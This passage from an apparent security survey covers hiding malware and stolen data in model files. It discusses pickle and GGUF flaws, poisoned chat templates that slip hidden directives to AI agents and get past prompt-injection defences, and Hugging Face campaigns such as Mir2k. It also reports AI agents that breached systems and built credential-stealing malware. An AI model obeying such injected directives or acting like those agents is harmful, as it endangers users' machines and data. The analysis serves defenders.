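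The accuracy figures are also less precise than the paper suggests. Each evaluation used 512 test items, and Foundjem and colleagues call this sufficient to detect changes of under 1% reliably, because one item is worth 0.195 points. But a difference of one item is too small to distinguish from chance. Even if the clean and altered models answer the same 512 items, and only the clean model is right whenever they disagree, McNemar's test (in its usual two-sided form) needs at least six disagreements, or 1.2 points, to reach the 5% level. The worst loss from embedding a payload was 0.78 points, or four items, which could easily be chance. If the two models disagree on 2% of items, the margin of error on a single comparison is about 1.2 points either way. Averaging over several models narrows this margin somewhat, and the results give no sign of serious damage, but they cannot establish that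 each model lost less than a point.

Reordering, the other deliberate defence, does not depend on which bits hold the payload. Wood and Stringer found that their reordering method also removed payloads stored in the signs of TinyLlama's weights. Overwriting low-order bits would leave those payloads intact.

The table below summarises these results. "Untested" means that none of these studies reports a result, and "loss expected" means that researchers predict the payload will be destroyed but report no measurement.

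| Alteration | Low-order bits | MaleficNet | MEASER | Order of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-tuning | Survives | Survives | Survives | Untested |
| LoRA | Destroyed | Survives | Survives | Untested |
| Full fine-tuning | Destroyed | Survives (0.02 MB payload) | Untested | Untested |
| Zeroing individual weights | Destroyed | Survives (0.02 MB payload) | Untested | Loss expected |
| Removing whole neurons | Loss expected | Loss expected | Untested | Untested |
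| Eight-bit quantisation | Destroyed | Survives | Survives | Loss expected |
| Four-bit quantisation | Destroyed | Survives | Survives | Loss expected |
| Overwriting low-order bits | Destroyed | Untested | Survival claimed, no error rates | Untested |
| Reordering neurons and token lists | Destroyed | Destroyed | Untested | Destroyed |

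## How a stored payload comes to run

Numbers in a weight file do nothing by themselves, so a payload hidden among them needs an extractor. The attacker has to get the extractor onto the machine or persuade someone to run it there, and the method largely determines whether the attack shows in the model's answers.

### Load-time code

The most direct way to run a stored payload is with load-time code, meaning instructions in a model file or its repository that the computer runs while opening the model. In a pickle file, some instructions can read a payload from the weights and start it, and the rest can then build a working model whose answers are unchanged.

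Most attackers who use pickle don't try to hide the malware. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that posed as a well-known language model but contained no real weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The repository was downloaded 108 times in its three days on the hub. Anyone who tried to benchmark the model would have found out at once that it didn't work, but the shell would already have been open.

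In early 2025 ReversingLabs found two files that ran malware and then failed because someone had deliberately broken the pickle partway through. Python carries out a pickle's instructions in order, so it made the malicious call before it reached the damage. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that the files used an unusual archive format, which PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open. Karlo Zanki, who analysed them, thought they looked more like a trial of the technique than an attack on real users.

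PyTorch closed the easiest version of this route in January 2025, when version 2.6 made the restricted loader the default. This protects only users who have the new version and leave the restriction on. Python's own pickle loader has no approved list, and plenty of other software still uses it. Attackers also still try this route. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described two files named as if they held LoRA weights. Opening them with PyTorch's loading function ran shell commands, read sensitive files, collected environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys) and connected to outside servers. A current PyTorch should refuse such files by default, so the uploader was presumably counting on old installations or on users who had turned the restriction off.

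### Code from outside the model file

Some model repositories include their own Python code, which the standard libraries normally run only if the user allows it. That code then has the same permissions as any other program the user starts. A safe weight format doesn't protect against this, because the code is in a separate file. Even if the code is malicious, the model itself can be genuine and give correct answers.

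The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter repository was a cruder case, in which users ran the malicious script themselves. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators found six more repositories with a similar script, five of which had "GGUF" in their names. The GGUF format did not protect anyone who ran the script that came with the model.

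Flaws in the loading software can also let a payload run. For safetensors and GGUF files, such a flaw is the only way that opening the file could start a payload. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records one in llama.cpp's code for reading GGUF files, with a severity of 8.9 out of 10. The flaw is an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space the program has set aside for it, so the number wraps round to a small one. A program that uses this wrong number to reserve memory will reserve too little, and may then read or write past the end of it. An attacker who controls the data written there can sometimes take over the program. The developers have fixed this flaw.

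An attacker who exploits such a flaw carefully could let the model finish loading and work normally. A less careful attack would probably crash the program, which a functional test would reveal, although the tester might blame a damaged download.

The extractor may also be part of another program already on the machine, as in conventional stegomalware. Liu and colleagues give the example of an apparently ordinary image analyser that extracts malicious code from a picture and runs it. A model file could replace the picture. The program would read the weights as plain data without running the model, so the model's answers would reveal nothing about the extraction. But the attacker would first have to get that program onto the machine.

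### Two laboratory demonstrations

Liu and colleagues designed StegoNet to avoid the companion program. They assume that the victim runs the model on an isolated computer with a firewall and anti-malware software, and that the attacker has no network connection to it. The attacker can influence only the model's input, so the trigger is a real object in front of the camera.

A classifier gives each category a raw score, called a logit. In StegoNet, code supplied with the model checks these scores and runs the payload when they match a pattern chosen by the attacker. A trigger that depends on the exact scores is unreliable, because they change with the light and the camera angle. For example, a mug might score 8.1 for "cup", 5.2 for "bowl" and 3.9 for "vase" in one photograph, and 7.6, 5.5 and 3.4 in another. The order of the scores is the same in both photographs. Liu and colleagues therefore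 also proposed a rank trigger, which depends on this order, and a version of it that uses fine-tuning to make it more reliable. They built a prototype on the Jetson TX2, a small Nvidia computer for embedded devices.

The payload can run without changing the classifier's answer, so the mug is still labeled a cup. If a benchmark happened to include a picture that matched the pattern, the payload would run during the test and the score would stay the same.

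However, the weights cannot monitor the model's output, so code that does this has to come with the model. Liu and colleagues suggest delivering that code through insecure deserialisation, in which a loader runs instructions from the file it opens. StegoNet's trigger is an object in the physical world, but it works only if the attacker's code has already run on the machine.

Hitaj and colleagues took the self-contained model further with MaleficNet, a file that extracted and ran its own malware as soon as someone opened it with a machine learning library's default loading function. The malware ran without a companion program or any particular input to the model. They assumed that the attacker loses all access to the model after publishing it, so the file had to contain everything the attack needed.

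That file can fairly be called self-extracting because its load-time code extracted the payload from the weights. PyTorch's current default would block that code, leaving the payload in the weights with nothing to start it, however well it survived fine-tuning. The robustness results from the MaleficNet experiments still hold, but an attacker targeting an up-to-date PyTorch user now needs another way to run the extractor.

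### The Mir2k campaign

GGUF files have no load-time code, so the people behind the Mir2k campaign got the user to run the extractor.

According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), they used a new Hugging Face account called Mir2k to create 14 repositories on 22 November 2026. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B. The other two offered "uncensored" versions of real models, Qwen3.5-9B and Inkling 2 Mini. Uncensored models are altered to refuse fewer requests. They seldom come from the original developer, so people who want one are used to downloading from strangers.

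The two files were uploaded on 22 and 24 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) and Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026), which both draw on Düzgün's investigation. Other press accounts give mid-November, which cannot be right for the Inkling file because Thinking Machines Lab released the original model only on 20 November, according to IT之家's *TML 发布循环 Transformer 模型 Inkling 2 Mini，多项表现在 100B 以内领先*.

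Each file had an 11.47 MB Windows program after its last tensor. The program, called ollie, is a remote access trojan, which gives an outsider control of the computer. The Qwen file stored it unchanged, followed by about half a megabyte of filler, while the Inkling file stored it compressed. A four-bit file of a nine-billion-weight model is roughly 5 GB, so an extra 11 MB would make it about 0.2% larger, which users are unlikely to notice.

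For the first few days nothing could start the trojan, because the chat templates were still clean. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates added a system message to every conversation, which is a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's words and that most chat programs do not display. The message was in French and told the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. As Düzgün explains, this line read the hidden program out of the model file on the user's disk and started it. Mir2k's second version searched more widely for the model file, which suggests that the first had failed for people who kept their models in a different folder.

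In this attack, the trojan is the payload, and the unread bytes at the end of the file are the carrier. The printed line is the extractor, and the trigger is the user who copies it into PowerShell and runs it. Loading the model or chatting with it does not run the trojan. The template can only add text to the conversation, so it cannot start a program by itself.

Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker planting a program in a model file and switching the template days later, though each step was already known on its own.

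#### What a functional test would have shown

A test on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, no matter how many questions it included, because the templates were clean and the trojan was in bytes that were not read.

After 26 November, every answer should have begun with a command. Anyone who read a few replies would have seen it, unless the model ignored its instructions. An automatic benchmark might still have missed it. Some multiple-choice tests don't use the chat template and instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D. Others search the reply for the final answer and ignore everything before it. A tester who used a standard template instead of the one in the file would not have seen the command either, because the file's template would never have run.

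Mir2k had to show a visible command because its payload needed a person's help to run. When load-time code starts a payload, the model's answers can stay unchanged. The attackers in this campaign gave up concealment in the output to get a trigger that worked in a format without load-time code.

It is hard to say whether many people would paste such a line. It would look strange at the top of a recipe, but less so in an answer about programming, where people expect commands. Other attackers have used the same trick. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog, a software security company, found 3,501 pages on Hugging Face that led visitors towards a fake download site, which told them to copy a command and paste it into the Windows Run box. That campaign did not involve an AI model, and we cannot tell from the number of pages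 how many people followed the instructions.

#### How many people were affected

The two Mir2k files had 1,488 and 458 downloads by 27 November. The figure of more than 2,400 "victims" in Düzgün's headline also includes downloads from a second campaign. Düzgün acknowledges in the same report that downloads are not people, and KIberblick points out that this contradicts the headline.

Even the lower total of 1,946 probably overstates the danger. Anyone who downloaded a file before 26 November has the trojan but not the template that prints the command. The template is inside the GGUF file, so changing it on Hugging Face did not affect existing copies unless people downloaded the file again. Some people who got the new template must have been using a Mac or Linux, where the Windows program would not run, and others will not have pasted the command. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

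Hugging Face had disabled both repositories by 29 November, along with three from the second campaign.

### Templates that wait for a phrase

That second campaign came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents, which are models that can act through tools, for example by running commands. According to Faisal, the account published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and promoted them to security professionals.

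The template in these files adds nothing to most messages. It checks the user's latest message for a specific two-word phrase that begins many ordinary questions. When it finds the phrase, it inserts a fake system directive that tells the agent to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window. The user sees only their own question and the model's reply.

The script can run only if the model is working as an agent with access to PowerShell, the model follows the directive, and the agent software lets it run the command without asking. A user who only chats with the model is safe from the script, because the model can only write text about it. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so nobody outside the campaign knows what it did.

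Unlike Mir2k's files, the timdedid models contained no program. Their template held only an instruction to fetch the payload from a website. They also fall outside the definition of a hidden payload used for the Privacy Filter impostor, although the malicious instruction was inside the model file.

A functional test would almost certainly have included the phrase. Even if only one benchmark question in 20 contained it, a set of 100 questions would have a 99.4% chance of including it at least once. But the test could still have missed the phrase's effect. Most benchmarks give the model no tools, so the most likely symptom would be a strange reply or an attempt to call a missing tool, and a marking script would count either as an ordinary wrong answer. If the benchmark did give the model a real command line, the test itself could have downloaded and run the script.

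On 29 November, after the files had been removed from Hugging Face, KIberblick found a copy on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. Its digital fingerprint matched the malicious file's.

#### The research behind the technique

Pillar Security (2025) described poisoned chat templates in GGUF files 16 months before these campaigns came to light. It also found that an attacker could make a repository's web page show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. In June 2025, Pillar reported this to Hugging Face and to the developers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally. Neither classed it as a vulnerability in their platform, and both left users to vet the models they download.

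In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel and colleagues (2026) then measured how well the technique works. They tested 18 models from seven families on four inference engines (the programs that run models). Their templates added hidden instructions only when a trigger phrase appeared. When the phrase was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, the templates made models include a web address of the attacker's choice more than 80% of the time. When the phrase was absent, the researchers measured no loss of performance.

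That last result follows almost directly from how a template works. If the condition is not met and the template adds nothing, the model receives exactly the text that a clean template would have produced. Its answers are therefore identical, rather than just too similar for a test to tell apart. A dormant backdoor is much easier to create this way than with the cryptographic constructions, and it needs no training or change to the weights.

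A backdoor in the chat template is also far easier to find. A handful of questions containing the trigger phrase would reveal a fall from 90% to 15%. A tester who has only the model's answers may never guess the phrase, but one who opens the template can read the condition in plain text. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* makes the same point and adds that the practical difficulty is that people do not yet treat templates as code that matters for security. It counted over 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026, of which only around 2,600 had distinct chat templates, few enough for a small team to read.

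Fogel and colleagues tested poisoned templates on agents in 3,868 trials across two existing benchmarks. The templates took over the agents' use of tools when the trigger appeared and had no effect otherwise. They also got past every defence the benchmarks offered against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. The defences probably failed because they make the model, or the software around it, treat that outside material as untrusted. A template's text doesn't arrive as outside material and can take the place of an instruction from the model's operator, which the model has learned to follow.

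Attackers can rely on the model to follow a backdoor instruction instead of putting a trigger in the template. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a template that puts such an instruction in the system prompt of models that sort text into categories. Mir2k's template also put its instruction in the system message. The drawback for the attacker is that the instruction is present in every conversation, so even ordinary answers may differ slightly from those of a clean copy.

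Not all of these findings carry over to the November campaigns. The laboratory figures come from templates that the researchers designed and tested themselves, on models that mostly followed instructions. The timdedid files used a model with only 1.7 billion weights, and a model that small may well fail to use a tool correctly even when it responds to an instruction to do so.

### Is there any point in hiding malware in the weights?

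Lukasz Olejnik, the security researcher who commented on EvilModel in Vice, objected that attackers have little need to hide malware in a model if they can already run an extractor on the victim's computer. They could use the same access to run the malware directly or download it. This objection applies to all the methods of hiding malware in weights.

For an attack that relies on the user, a simple extractor is more useful than a well-hidden payload, and the recorded attacks support this. The Qwen2 impostor's pickle opened a reverse shell directly, so there was nothing to extract. The Privacy Filter impostor's script downloaded its malware. Mir2k hid a program at the end of a model file, where it needed no encoding, so the extraction code fitted on one line. Reading the trojan out of the weights would have taken considerably more code, and the model would have had to print all of it correctly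 at the top of every answer, for a user who was willing to paste it.

Wood and Stringer point out that an extractor made of ordinary tensor operations looks harmless and gives a malware scanner nothing to match. But a script that downloads a program doesn't contain any malicious bytes either, and it is shorter. The extractor also has to start the program it recovers, and that step looks much the same wherever the program came from. The disguise is unnecessary if nobody reads the code, and someone who reads it closely should still find it odd that a model loader turns weights into a program and runs it.

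The disguise therefore helps mainly against hurried readers and against scanners that check files without monitoring what they do when they run. Both are common, but the benefit is still modest for a lot of work.

Hiding a payload in a model separates delivery from execution. The malware arrives inside a large file that the victim wanted, with no suspicious activity at the time, and runs later without a second download. Someone monitoring the network for incoming programs sees only a model being downloaded.

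Mir2k shows that this can work, but that it achieves less than one might expect. The trojan was on Hugging Face for days with a clean template, and anyone who inspected the template in that time would have found nothing wrong. The repositories could also collect downloads, which later visitors might take as a sign of trust. But people who downloaded the early version were not infected by the later one, because the new template never reached them. Those who did receive the command had downloaded it together with the trojan, and the only step between delivery and execution was that they had to paste something.

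One clear advantage of separation is that the payload stays available. An attack that depends on a website fails if the site goes down. Düzgün could not obtain timdedid's script from its website, but every copy of the Mir2k files still contains the trojan. This availability also helps defenders, who could analyze the trojan at leisure because the attackers had distributed some 1,900 copies of it.

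Neither reply gives much reason to use the weights in particular. Mir2k got the benefits of separate delivery from bytes at the end of a file. Hiding a payload in the weights is attractive only where such simpler hiding places are unavailable. The safetensors loader, for example, rejects a file with extra data after the last tensor. Converting a model to a new format also removes such data, because the software copies the tensors and leaves behind any other bytes.

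The technique is most useful against an isolated computer like the one Liu and colleagues imagined. A script on such a machine cannot download anything, so the malware has to arrive in a file that the owner chooses to install, and anti-malware software may check that file first. Hiding the payload in the model's weights could get it past that check. However, the extractor still has to arrive as code that comes with the model, and an owner careful enough to isolate the computer may also be careful enough not to run that code.

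Olejnik's objection is therefore right about most attacks on ordinary, connected computers, and nothing in the record up to the end of November 2026 contradicts it. It would be somewhat weaker if model hubs rejected files with trailing bytes and checked every template, because attackers would have fewer easy places to put a program, though they would still need someone or something to run the extractor.

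## Command and control and data theft

The Mir2k trojan reached its victims inside a model file, received commands from its controllers and sent them stolen data. The model file only delivered the trojan, though press reports tend not to distinguish delivery from the other two steps. Command and control (sending orders to malware that is already running) and exfiltration (taking data out of a system without permission) both need something that a downloaded model does not provide.

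Once someone downloads a model, its author cannot change that copy and learns only that the hub's download counter has gone up. Hitaj and colleagues make the same assumption for MaleficNet. An attacker can put instructions in the file beforehand, such as to wait for a certain date, but cannot respond to what the malware finds without a two-way channel, usually a network connection. A running program has to open that channel, because weights cannot.

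### How the Mir2k trojan took orders

According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), once a victim had pasted the printed command, the trojan connected to its control server through Tor. Tor is a network of volunteer-run relays that pass on encrypted traffic so that nobody watching one end can see the other. The trojan could install itself permanently in Windows, record keystrokes, read the clipboard, take screenshots and watch through the webcam. It could also steal passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave and access the Phantom and MetaMask cryptocurrency wallets. When the computer was idle, it mined the cryptocurrency Monero.

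None of this traffic passed through the model. A victim who deleted the GGUF file after running the command would still have had the trojan, and one who kept chatting would have seen the same answers as before. Someone watching the network would have seen a connection to Tor, but not the control server behind it. The addresses of most Tor relays are public, so a company firewall can flag these connections, and one would look odd on an office computer that doesn't normally use Tor.

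### Updates as one-way delivery

An attacker who controls a repository can replace the model after publishing it, as Mir2k did with its chat templates. The change affected only new downloads, because copies already downloaded kept their clean templates. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, compares the tactic to raising fish before netting them, which overstates what the attackers achieved. By 黃's figures, the five malicious repositories of the two November campaigns gained another 379 downloads between 27 November and their removal on the 29th. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k file in those days got the version that printed the command.

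Federated learning delivers updates far more reliably, because fetching new weights is part of how it works. It lets many participants, such as hospitals or phones, train one model without sharing their data. A server sends out the current weights, each chosen participant trains a copy on its own data and returns the changes, and the server averages them. As Hitaj and colleagues set it out, a round with *n*′ participants gives

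Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ + (α / n′) × (ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔWₙ′)

where Wₜ is the current set of weights, each ΔW is one participant's change, and α sets the size of the step. A malicious participant can add a payload to its own ΔW, and the server will then distribute the result to everyone.

Hitaj and colleagues tried this with their spread-spectrum method, MaleficNet, among 100 participants, one of them malicious. They report that one round was enough to embed the payload in the shared model.

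Averaging makes this harder because it dilutes each participant's contribution. If all 100 participants took part in a round and α were 1, the attacker would have to submit a change of 0.1 to change a weight in the shared model by 0.001. That is five times the size of a typical weight in the earlier spread-spectrum example. With ten participants, the attacker would need to submit a change of only 0.01. A server that checks the size of each contribution could reject or shrink an outsized one, although some federated systems hide individual contributions from the server to protect privacy.

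Every participant would also receive the payload in the same form, so the attacker could not use it to address one victim. MaleficNet's self-extracting file relied on code that runs when the model is loaded. Participants would receive only the weights, which cannot include such code, so the extractor would have to reach the other participants in some other way.

Federated learning has a return path because participants both send and receive changes to the model. Malware could in principle use the shared model to pass messages between two participants' machines, with one exchange per round, but it would already have to be running on both. The MaleficNet experiment tested only whether a payload could get into the model.

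### DeepC2: a network that recognises its controller

A neural network can also support command and control by helping malware identify the attacker's account on a social network. Malware that takes commands from social network posts usually contains an account name, or a rule for generating one, so a defender who analyzes a sample can find the account and have it closed before the attacker uses it.

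In *DeepC2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) replaced the name with a picture that the malware can recognise but does not contain. (Three of them later wrote *EvilModel*.) The attacker trains a small (2.42 MB) network that turns a profile picture into a list of 128 numbers. The malware carries the network and the lists for pictures the attacker plans to use. At agreed times, it looks through posts on a trending Twitter topic, computes the 128 numbers for each poster's picture, and treats a poster whose numbers nearly match a stored list as its controller.

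The orders are hidden in ordinary-looking tweets. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and the attacker generates variations on real tweets until the hash of one happens to begin with the 16 bits to be sent. Two tweets carry 32 bits, enough for an internet address. In the trials the attacker had 219,335 variations to choose from on average. The chance that at least one of them matches a given 16 bits is

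1 − (1 − 2⁻¹⁶)²¹⁹³³⁵ ≈ 96.5%

so both halves of an address should succeed about 93% of the time. The measured rate was 90.3%.

Wang and colleagues ran the malware's side of the exchange on seven rented servers in cities from Bangalore to Toronto and sent 47 commands. All seven servers received every command correctly. After collecting the tweets, they took between five seconds and about four and a half minutes to find the controller.

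The orders in this experiment were internet addresses, and the tweets carried no data back from the infected machine. To report what it had found, the malware would have to connect to the address it had received, as ordinary malware does. DeepC2 hides how the malware and its operator find each other but does not handle their later communication.

How well it hides even that is debatable. Wang and colleagues assume that defenders have the network and the lists of numbers, and they tried to reconstruct a usable picture from the numbers. Their best attempt came within a distance of 0.050 of the target numbers, but the malware accepts nothing above 0.02. They tried only one approach, which was to train a second network to draw pictures from numbers. A defender could instead take any picture and adjust it little by little until its numbers match. The paper argues against the threat from specially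 altered pictures but does not test it. A defender who succeeded could pose as the controller, but could not issue orders if the malware required a digital signature, as the paper recommends.

The scheme is easier to spot in network traffic. An infected machine regularly opens a trending topic and fetches up to a thousand posts along with the posters' pictures, and Wang and colleagues identify this periodic traffic as a sign of infection. They also suggest that defenders share samples with the social networks, which can then look for the attacker's accounts as they appear. Testing the quality of the neural network's output would not help, because the model correctly recognises pictures for the malware, whose user never sees the results.

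### Borrowed services

More recent attackers have used AI companies' services for command traffic without hiding anything in a model. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its internal systems. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that made the company's processing software run code. The agent then carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived machines and kept moving its command channel between public services. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models.

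*Hiding in the AI Traffic* (2025) describes a similar research design for red teams, who attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. A central AI agent directs others that explore the target's network. They communicate through a cloud relay using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. This traffic doesn't stand out in a company where many programs use AI services all day. The paper suggests that defenders look for subtle patterns of MCP misuse or plant false data that would lead the agents to reveal themselves.

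In designs like this, the AI service serves as the malware's communication channel, as Twitter does in DeepC2 and Tor does in the Mir2k trojan. The model behind the service may be genuine, so inspecting its weights or testing its answers would reveal nothing about the malware.

### Malware that steals from the computer

Malware delivered by a malicious model most commonly steals data by reading files and passwords on the computer and sending them to the attacker. This does not require command and control. The Privacy Filter impostor's program, for example, sent what it stole to a website. The Hacker News reports that the scheduled task that started the program was deleted before the computer next restarted. The attackers stored the next step on a public text-sharing site so they could change the payload without changing the repository, but this affected only later victims.

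Attackers can also send stolen data to a legitimate site. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, April 2026) describes an attack that used a malicious package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, rather than an AI model. The package's operator was already distributing malware through Hugging Face and had begun storing the stolen data there too, in private datasets.

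#### The agent that stole its own keys

A case from November 2026 combined this trick with fake models. JFrog, the security company that had counted the game-cheat pages, traced it to ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work. Earlier that month, Ofonagoro (2026) had reported in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* that, according to Check Point's research, criminals were already using ARTEX to steal credentials and signing certificates.

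ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a repository that a new account published on 24 November. It looked like a fine-tuned Llama model but contained a program for stealing credentials instead of weights. The uploader had provided three ways to start the program: the configuration file pointed to Python code in the repository, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was written to break out of the restricted engine that normally renders it. A current PyTorch with default settings blocks the pickles, and Hugging Face's transformers library blocks the template, but some servers render templates without that restriction, which could let a template run code.

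Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine where it was made and, working as designed, posted the agent's own secrets to Hugging Face. They included an OpenAI key, a database password and a task list, from which JFrog learned that the agent ran on GPT-5.4 and was also operating a phishing server. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

About five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second model aimed at servers that run AI models for many users. It had no weights, so there were no pickle files for a scanner to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. A functional test would have failed immediately because there were no weights to load. But if the tester had allowed the repository's code to run, the theft would have happened before the software looked for any weights.

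The program had no control server. It used an access token built into its code to save what it found as a new file in the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. On the network, this would look like normal traffic between a model server and Hugging Face, except that the server was uploading data instead of downloading it. ThreatRoundup therefore advises letting such machines download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from any real victim.

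### Data carried out in the weights

A model that passes from the victim to the attacker can also carry stolen data. Unlike in the attacks in earlier sections, the payload is the victim's data and the extractor runs on the attacker's own machine, so it doesn't need to be hidden. The attacker still needs code on the victim's side to write the data into the weights, but that code can pass for part of the training software.

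Attackers can also hide data in weights to steal it, a use that Olejnik's objection does not address. Malware on a connected computer can send files over the network. But some organisations train models on private data in a sealed environment and let only the finished model leave, so the model may be the only way to get the data out.

#### Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, studied exactly this situation. A data owner trains a model with code from a malicious provider, who cannot watch the training or communicate with the code. Later the provider gets either the model file or just the right to query the model. The paper tests four methods:

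- **Low-order bits.** After training, the code compresses and encrypts some of the training data and writes it into the last bits of the weights.
- **Correlation.** During training, an extra term in the formula that the training minimises pushes the weights to rise and fall with the brightness of the pixels in the stolen images.
- **Signs.** A similar term pushes each weight to be positive or negative according to one bit of the data.
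- **Extra training examples.** The code adds artificial inputs whose labels spell out the stolen data, and the model memorises them along with its real task.

The provider needs the model file to recover data hidden by the first three methods. A data owner reading the code could mistake the correlation and sign terms for regularisation, a standard technique that keeps weights from growing too large. The fourth method requires only queries. The provider regenerates the same artificial inputs, submits them and reads the data from the model's answers.

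The table shows results for two image classifiers with about 460,000 weights each. One sorts small photographs into the ten CIFAR-10 categories, and the other classifies faces as male or female. Pixel error is the average error per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Method | Ten categories: data recovered | Pixel error | Accuracy change (points) | Faces: data recovered | Pixel error | Accuracy change (points) |
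|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | 1.0 MB | none | −0.14 | 1.2 MB | none | −0.11 |
| Correlation | 455 images | 29.9 | −1.80 | 200 images | 15.0 | −0.16 |
| Signs | 56 images | 3.5 | −0.58 | 25 images | 0.15 | +0.01 |
| Extra examples | 25 images | 7.6 | −0.69 | 17 images | 11.4 | −0.50 |

The ten-category test has 10,000 images, so a measured accuracy near 93% has a standard error of about 0.26 points. The loss from the low-order method is too small to distinguish from that error. The correlation method's 1.8-point loss would be clear in a comparison with an honestly trained model, while the losses from the other two methods are near the limit of what the test can detect. But the data owner can make this comparison only if they train a second model using somebody else's code.

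The best result for capacity came from a text classifier with 2.6 million weights, which carried about 57 million bits in its low-order bits. These held 70% of its training documents in compressed form, which were recovered exactly, and the classifier's accuracy rose by 0.02 points. Song and colleagues used up to 22 bits of each 32-bit weight, which would be impossible in a bfloat16 file because each weight has only 16 bits. As with malware, today's much larger models make up for the smaller capacity per weight.

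Theft by query is much slower. The gender classifier returns one bit per answer, so each face took 10,000 queries (2,500 pixels at four bits each), or 170,000 queries for all 17. An observer who saw only the answers would find nothing wrong, since each is either "male" or "female". But the artificial images were black except for a single pixel, and 170,000 of them would not look like normal use. For text, the artificial inputs were jumbles of words. The provider did not need to know the vocabulary of the private documents. When it used word lists from public sources, about 94% of the words recovered from a newsgroup classifier were correct, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

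#### Medical scans

Hospitals have adopted the sealed arrangement on platforms where researchers can train models on patients' scans and export the models but not the images. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement*, published in September 2026, is about a dishonest researcher on such a platform.

The researcher first trains a compression network on similar scans from elsewhere. It reduces each image to 512 numbers that resemble the random numbers training normally starts from. On the platform, the researcher uses these numbers as a new model's starting weights, then trains the model as usual. Training changes the weights, but not enough to destroy the images. After export, the researcher reads back the 512 numbers for each image, and a generator network redraws the image from them.

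The team hid 1,641 images in about 10% of a 30 MB model. Similarity to the original images and task performance are both scored out of 100. The task scores are standard measures of how well the model classifies X-rays or outlines tumours.

| Scans | Similarity of recovered images | Task score, clean | Task score, with hidden images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 64.4 | 75.9 | 73.6 |
| Brain MRI | 83.2 | 77.0 | 73.9 |
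| Abdominal CT | 53.2 | 81.5 | 81.0 |

The model could hold 99 complete brain scans, or about 15,000 images, when nearly all of its weights were used. The paper reports that task performance stays stable as the share of weights used for storage rises, which seems less strange given that the starting weights would have been random anyway. An older method that stores images as bits recovered them far more accurately, with a similarity of 95.4 for brain MRI and no loss on the task, but it had room for only 67.

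The brain MRI score fell by three points, which is enough for the platform to notice if it has a clean model to compare with. It usually does not have one, and honest research also often produces mediocre scores.

The image counts alone don't show how serious the threat to patients is. The similarity scores measure how closely the recovered scans resemble the originals, but the team did not test whether anyone could identify a patient or make a diagnosis from them. A generator trained to draw realistic anatomy may produce a convincing brain with important details wrong. The score of 53.2 for abdominal CT makes this seem a real possibility. However, the researcher could get sharper images by accepting a worse model.

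In all these cases, the only visible network activity is the export of a model, which the organisation has approved. Someone who opens the file finds the expected number of weights, with plausible values. The training code was suspicious, but in the scenario that Song and colleagues describe, the environment is wiped once training ends.

#### Training recipes

Some secrets, such as the training settings that the (A)iSpy add-on steals, are small enough to hide almost anywhere. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that finding good settings for a seven-billion-weight Llama model can take up to 20 days on a GPU, whereas the add-on can read them in under a second.

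The add-on leaks the settings through the model instead of sending them over the network, because companies monitor outgoing connections. If the company publishes the model's weights, the attacker reads the settings from those. If the company only lets customers query the model, the add-on slips extra examples into the training data that teach the model to answer certain reading-comprehension questions with ordinary English words that encode the settings. The attacker then asks those questions like any other customer. Both methods recovered the settings without error.

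The weight route changes only tens of thousands of weights out of billions, so it should have no measurable effect on the model's main task. The query route adds only a few odd answers to questions that nobody else is likely to ask. It is also much harder to spot in a log than the 170,000 queries for 17 faces.

### Secrets in ordinary text

A downloaded model can leak what is typed into it even when a company runs it on its own servers with no outside connection. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) considers a bank that runs a model this way and publishes some of its output. If the supplier has trained the model to do so, the published text can contain secrets from the prompts.

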